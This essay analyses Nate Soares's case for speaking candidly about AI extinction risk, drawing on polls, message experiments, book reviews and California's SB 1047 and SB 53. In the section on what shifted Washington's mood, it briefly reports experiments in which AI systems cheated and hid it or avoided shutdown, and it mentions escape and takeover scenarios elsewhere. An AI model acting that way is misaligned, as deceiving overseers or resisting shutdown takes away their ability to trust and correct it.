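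This is useful evidence because the organiser had believed the opposite and acted on that belief. But PauseAI didn't send the same artists a message about extinction, and one might have done no better. The artists may also have cared a lot about copyright but doubted that a group with other priorities would fight for it. If so, the case supports Soares's worry about mismatched motives more than it supports 2a.

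### What polls show

Many people accept that AI might cause extinction. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with the scientists' statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published in 2023. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many argued that other threats were more imminent.

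People can agree that AI is dangerous without making it a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It reports that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, but that people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

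Exactly a quarter of the voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who expected it and did. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction treats AI as a top issue, hardly a larger share than among other voters (the figures are rounded). It is too harsh to say the others don't care, since someone can dread extinction and still name prices and health care first. But telling voters plainly that AI may kill them evidently isn't enough to make them act on it, even when they agree.

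One of Soares's commenters described two ways the warning can fail. Advocates can state their view boldly, attract ridicule and lose the argument, or they can gather impressive endorsements and find that nobody bothers to argue. Boldness makes ridicule more likely and indifference less likely. The polls suggest that indifference is now the greater danger with the general public. This favours Soares's claim 3 if speakers fear ridicule, but if they fear that listeners will agree and then do nothing, they are often right.

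### What experiments show

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, another saw five about AI's present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

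Participants then rated how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. The catastrophe headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

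The same headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, and about equally serious if they happened. This offers some reassurance to advocates who worry that mentioning extinction will ruin a conversation about other harms, though the shift in opinion was small.

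The message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025 counts more against 2a. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four random messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

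Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the kind of substitute Soares complains about beat the concern he wants people to voice. But the method only ranks messages against each other, and a message that comes last could still persuade people. Survey panellists reading short messages are also in a very different situation from an official who can ask questions over dinner. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a line as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers people's defences against thoughts of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their focus groups may also help explain PauseAI's failure with the artists. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

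Soares has also tried blunt speech on a live audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about the book, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change theirs.

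Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience was unusual, since its estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had answered a similar question with 5%. There was no control group, some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number afterwards, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The result is still some evidence that newcomers curious enough to attend such a talk aren't put off by bluntness.

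None of these studies compares candid speech with hedged speech, and it seems no other study does. To test 2a, researchers could randomly assign listeners to hear speakers who fear extinction either say so or talk only about bioweapons, then measure trust in the speaker and support for action. To test 2b, they could add a third group that hears the speakers mumble their fear of extinction as if embarrassed by it.

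### The book's reception

The book tested plain speech on a larger and more public scale. Soares thought there was a real chance that, if its promoters did their job well, politicians, journalists and neighbours would be taking extinction-level dangers seriously by the end of 2025. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for print and e-books combined. But Soares had appealed for pre-orders, so the sales partly reflect how many supporters he already had.

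Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found it compelling and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicts. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest but "just wrong", and Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* thought the argument fatally flawed and would rather people worked on problems like climate change. Even in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the effective altruism movement, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work.

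Other critics took the danger seriously without accepting the book's confidence. Gary Marcus thought the situation was worrying, but not nearly as much as the book suggests. Steven Levy of *Wired* felt that its scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but couldn't be sure they were wrong. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviewed it for the national security site Lawfare. So a book with extinction in its title got a serious hearing in major publications, along with some of the ridicule that cautious speakers fear. Much of the criticism was about the argument itself, so a bolder or humbler delivery wouldn't have prevented it.

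Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, also used the book in Congress in January 2026. That is progress, since no member had been willing to endorse it publicly in June 2025, but Sherman is one of 535 members.

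## SB 1047, the Overton window and credibility

Soares's remaining arguments are that substitute concerns waste attention (2c), confuse people (2d), make enemies of possible allies (2e) and arouse suspicion (2f). His main example is SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September.

### What the bill asked for

In his MIRI essay, Soares understates the bill when he writes that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer couldn't release it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical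 harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to infrastructure. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and have outside auditors check their compliance every year. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

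Soares is right about the bill's language, though. Its findings warn that AI could help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, but don't mention extinction. The bill comes closest to his concern where it covers crimes an AI commits with little human oversight and incidents in which a model does things nobody asked for.

Legislators could still have learned what some of the bill's supporters feared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an official analysis for a hearing that June, opens with a letter from AI company employees who warn of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". It later quotes the 2023 statement on extinction in full and names the heads of AI labs who signed it. In his statement in the same document, Wiener talks about medicine,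 wildfires and "appropriate guardrails". The committee's staff were therefore blunter than the bill's author, which fits Soares's complaint about the people promoting the bill.

He also says that the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth" and that the legislature quickly removed them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the version of March 2024. Before training a model, developers had to certify under penalty of perjury that it lacked hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards. They couldn't begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, would use those capabilities to cause a critical harm. The final bill dropped the perjury clause and restricted the release of dangerous models, but no longer their training. That was a serious loss for anyone who fears that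 a superintelligence could escape before its makers release it. But legislators also strengthened parts of the bill. In June they planned to require outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start date to 2026.

### Two readings of the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

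These objections offer some support for 2d. A rule based on size looks clumsy if the danger is a chatbot giving bad medical advice or a program leaking private records, but it makes much more sense if the danger is superintelligence, because the first superintelligence will probably come from a very large training run. A bill that explained this might have been harder to fault on those grounds.

But a governor chooses which reasons to give in a veto message. Senator Wiener's office replied that the message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, which suggests that better wording wouldn't have satisfied Newsom. Fortune (2024) reports that he sought new guardrails from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had publicly opposed the bill and whose start-up had raised $230 million. On attention (2c), the message is a problem for Soares, because Newsom credits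 SB 1047 with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. The bill took up months of legislators' time, but they spent some of that time on the subject Soares wanted them to discuss.

Soares's friend who helped write SB 1047 concluded that his advice had been "dead wrong". The bill was slightly too controversial, the friend thought, and might have survived if it had been a little weaker. Soares concluded that it had failed to convey the danger. He admits that the veto didn't discriminate between the two views, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose the friend is 70% confident that the bill was too bold and gives the other 30% to Soares's view that it was too timid. If a veto was 60% likely on either view, the friend's confidence afterwards should be

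(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.7,

exactly what it was before. If Soares's view had made a veto only 30% likely, the friend's confidence should have risen to about 82%. The veto is evidence only to the extent that one view predicted it better.

The fate of a milder bill, SB 53, is more informative. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Also written by Wiener, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, so Soares's description of SB 1047 fits SB 53 better. The friend's view predicts that Newsom would sign the milder bill, but a year had passed since he vetoed SB 1047 and his expert group had since reported, so the weaker terms may not be the only reason he signed.

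Shlegeris argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, least of all the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047. Soares can accept this because he doesn't insist that a blunter bill would have passed. He replied that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed "a looming danger described by a variety of scientists and industry leaders". As he remembered it, he had told the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that he might be remembering this in a way that flattered him. He added that since Newsom vetoed the real bill, a different one might have had a better chance. That is true, but it also applies to the weaker bill his friend had in mind.

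They disagree more about the bill's value. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what he would want. Soares thinks its effect on the conversation was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because it implied that yearly reports could deal with the problem and that people couldn't mention extinction and be taken seriously. Someone who expects catastrophe unless governments stop the race will care mostly about how a bill affects people's understanding of the danger, while a person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks audits could lower it to 22% has good reason to want the audits.

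### Cruz, Vance and suspicion

Soares cites two Republicans as evidence that the bill confused and alienated people. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would "entrench the tech incumbents" and keep out new companies. Soares infers that politicians saw SB 1047 as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established firms use rules to shut out competitors. He also thinks the bill may have turned the two men against regulation.

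Neither quotation mentions SB 1047, and Cruz held his view before the bill existed, though it may have hardened his position. Fox News quotes him after a classified Senate briefing in July 2023 as saying that Democrats' rules would stifle innovation and let China take the lead. Wiener introduced his bill almost seven months later. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz makes much the same argument about federal rules, while praising a narrow bill against revenge pornography and deepfakes.

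Cruz had also heard about the larger danger. In January 2025, he asked Elon Musk on his podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. That June, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, was preparing advertisements to remind conservatives that Cruz and others had once voiced alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". Yet a year later he was still presenting AI as a race that either America or China will win (Townhall, 2026).

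Vance's case is similar. Soon after reading AI 2027, he was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real issue and had stopped treating AI as an ordinary industry. Both readings seem fair. Vance had understood the warning, so repeating it more plainly wouldn't answer him. He had raised its hardest practical problem, which is how each country could know that the other had stopped.

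This leaves little direct evidence for 2e. Cruz looks like the sort of ally Soares has in mind, someone alarmed by rogue AI who dislikes ordinary regulation, but nothing shows that a mild bill drove him away. Milder aims can also attract allies. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that labour organisations supported SB 1047. One of the bill's three sponsors was Economic Security California Action, and the bill would also have begun planning a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A bill solely about extinction might have lost some of this support.

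Soares asks why anyone who believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports, and says that listeners find this "fishy". It's a good question, but people often support measures that fall far short of what they think is needed. One commenter pointed out that a climate activist may want to end most carbon emissions and still back subsidies for solar power. Nobody finds this suspicious, presumably because the activist is open about wanting more. If so, listeners would be suspicious of people who hide their larger aim, and a sponsor who is candid about it might be able to propose a modest bill without seeming fishy.

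### Small gains and poisoned wells

Soares's talk of the Overton window suggests that bold speech moves the window and timid speech leaves it in place. In a 2024 online debate about AI policy, one participant argued that this picture had misled people who worry about AI, because it is hard to imagine accidentally closing a window while trying to open it. A radical demand can make the idea behind it and everyone associated with it look unreasonable. Policymakers have little time and judge proposals partly by the credibility of the people behind them. The participant thought the most effective groups in Washington instead use the ratchet effect, seeking small gains that are good in themselves, are hard to reverse and make the next step look smaller.

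The participant's example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It authorized a government office to collect information about the most powerful models, and a later law could expand that office instead of creating a new one. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this step didn't last. A law like SB 53 should be harder to undo than an executive order.

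Someone with long experience in Washington replied that Congress now passes fewer bills, and that those it does pass tend to be either very ambitious or huge packages that absorb many small proposals, so they thought the system favoured big requests. Another commenter had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them or wasted their time in meetings, and none said that visitors' ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about groups that didn't understand why something couldn't happen, such as a particular committee having to approve it first. This commenter concluded that people poison the well by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want.

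That is encouraging for Soares, but policymakers may be too polite to tell advocates they are too extreme, and those who find the ideas absurd may never agree to a meeting. The first participant also had a good answer, which is that the more radical a proposal is, the better its advocate has to explain it. Radical proposals also tend to need more complicated procedures, so their advocates have more chances to look ignorant.

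Both sides approved of the 2023 extinction statement and of Hinton's decision to leave Google, which had brought his warnings a lot of attention. They disagreed about Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, in which he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The first participant regularly heard "bombing datacenters" cited as an extreme idea. Sometimes this made a milder proposal sound reasonable, but people also used it as proof that those worried about AI were crazy or didn't understand politics. Others in the debate cited research on radical flanks, which suggests that extreme activists can increase support for moderate ones, though they acknowledged that some studies find the opposite.

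The statement named a danger, while the article also demanded a drastic remedy. Soares is asking for the courage to name the problem, so most of the complaints about poisoning the well don't apply to what he asks. They do apply to his advice on SB 1047, because he wanted the bill to have stronger rules as well as to be open about extinction.

Moderation gave SB 1047 less protection than its supporters might have hoped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to explain that the bill didn't license AI, ban models above a certain size or put a permanent kill switch in software people could download. Opponents can make a modest bill sound extreme, so sponsors who weaken it in advance may get little in return.

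### Whether anyone can steer the window

In 2026 another writer argued that these strategists, bold and cautious alike, claim to know too much. To shift the window on purpose, you have to predict how people will react to a statement, how others will react to them, and how journalists and opponents will interpret it. The writer cites "Defund the Police", a slogan some activists hoped in 2020 would make moderate reforms look sensible. Republicans instead used it against Democrats who had never supported it. The writer also cites the effective altruism movement, many of whose members spent years softening their warnings about AI until the public became interested almost overnight, for reasons unrelated to their careful phrasing. The writer advises people to say what they think is true in most cases, since they then at least learn who disagrees and why.

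The writer's distrust of forecasts about distant effects on public opinion supports Soares against people who keep quiet for the sake of such effects. It also undercuts him, because he relies on the same kind of forecast when he invites readers to "coordinate about breaking open the Overton window" and when he suspects that SB 1047 held the window together. Soares would do better to rest his case on simpler effects, such as whether a senator leaves a meeting knowing what the visitor fears.

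The writer's argument also applies less well to drafting bills. The writer accepts that planning can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and feedback comes quickly, but leaves open whether legislative negotiation is an exception. The drafters of SB 1047 knew who would vote on it and could count likely supporters after each amendment. They either misjudged the governor or knowingly took a risk that failed, but they weren't trying to predict public opinion several years ahead.

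### Credibility and false alarms

Soares thinks raising only a milder worry "spends down future credibility". If a lobbyist talks about AI-aided bioweapons this year and says next year that everyone is going to die, the legislator may be exasperated and wonder why nobody mentioned it before. This is plausible, and the damage grows with every meeting in which the lobbyist leaves out the larger fear. The lobbyist can avoid most of it by mentioning that fear once, early on, even if the rest of the conversation is about bioweapons.

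Warning too early carries the opposite risk. In 2023, soon after the extinction statement, one researcher cautioned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The researcher thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and imagined that in 2028 people would look back on a slightly silly panic, and politicians who had been embarrassed once would refuse to listen again just as the risk became acute. The researcher advised saying clearly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and avoiding antagonising people who work on AI's present harms.

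One person predicted in a reply that AI would keep doing impressive things, so hardly anyone would accuse the 2023 campaigners of crying wolf. Somebody else answered that impressive and useful products might reassure the public instead. So far the first prediction has held up better, because AI has advanced much faster than the researcher expected and the warnings have become more prominent. That could still change. The official at Soares's dinner in late 2024 spoke of a danger that could start within three years, and listeners may remember this as a firm date rather than a possibility.

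Even a calibrated warning carries this risk. If someone correctly puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, there is a 75% chance that it won't happen and the speaker will look like an alarmist. Giving the number helps a little, since it leaves a record of what the speaker claimed. Soares's definition of courage doesn't require predicting a date, and a speaker who doesn't have one in mind can honestly leave it out.

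### What moved the window

Shlegeris thinks the change of mood in Washington came "almost entirely" from AI's growing capabilities. Soares thinks capabilities mattered less. He says that congressional staffers had received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before OpenAI announced its o3 model and before the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, both of which made many people take AI more seriously. He thinks stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, did at least as much to change the mood as advances in capability did. He also credits people who had spent two years presenting such evidence to Congress, especially the blunt ones.

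His dates aren't enough to tell these causes apart. By the summer of 2023, staffers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had probably heard about the extinction statement. The causes also depend on one another, because a blunt speaker needs something to point to, such as an experiment, and somebody has to explain the experiment. In Engagious' focus groups, an incident persuaded conservatives after famous names had failed to, but a scriptwriter had to tell them about it first.

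One of Soares's commenters said their team met strong resistance to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI" in a report written mostly in 2023. By mid-2025, the commenter said, whole government offices took AGI seriously where it had once been hard to find a single person who did. The commenter thought honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted, but agreed with Soares's friend about 2023. The friend had also cautioned that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked for SB 1047. But one of these words was evidently acceptable in Sacramento by June 2024, when the Assembly committee used it on the first page of its analysis.

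The commenter gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The series was bold, but it urged the United States to build superintelligence before China. Officials can therefore learn to take superintelligence seriously from someone who wants the United States to win the race, while Soares wants to stop it.

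Soares had hoped for serious public attention to the danger by the end of 2025, and book reviewers gave it that attention before Congress did. People in the industry became much more outspoken during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Forbes Australia* reported that in November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His statement is courageous by most of Soares's standards, although the word "takeover" doesn't specify whether anyone would survive.

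Political leaders were vaguer. After talks with Xi Jinping that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". A listener would gather that something could go wrong, but not that AI might kill everyone.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed letting governments block risky training, much as the March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Axios*. This was Vance's complaint too, and here it was directed at a proposal that asked for far more than annual reports. Such suspicion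 seems to depend at least as much on who is asking as on how much they ask for.
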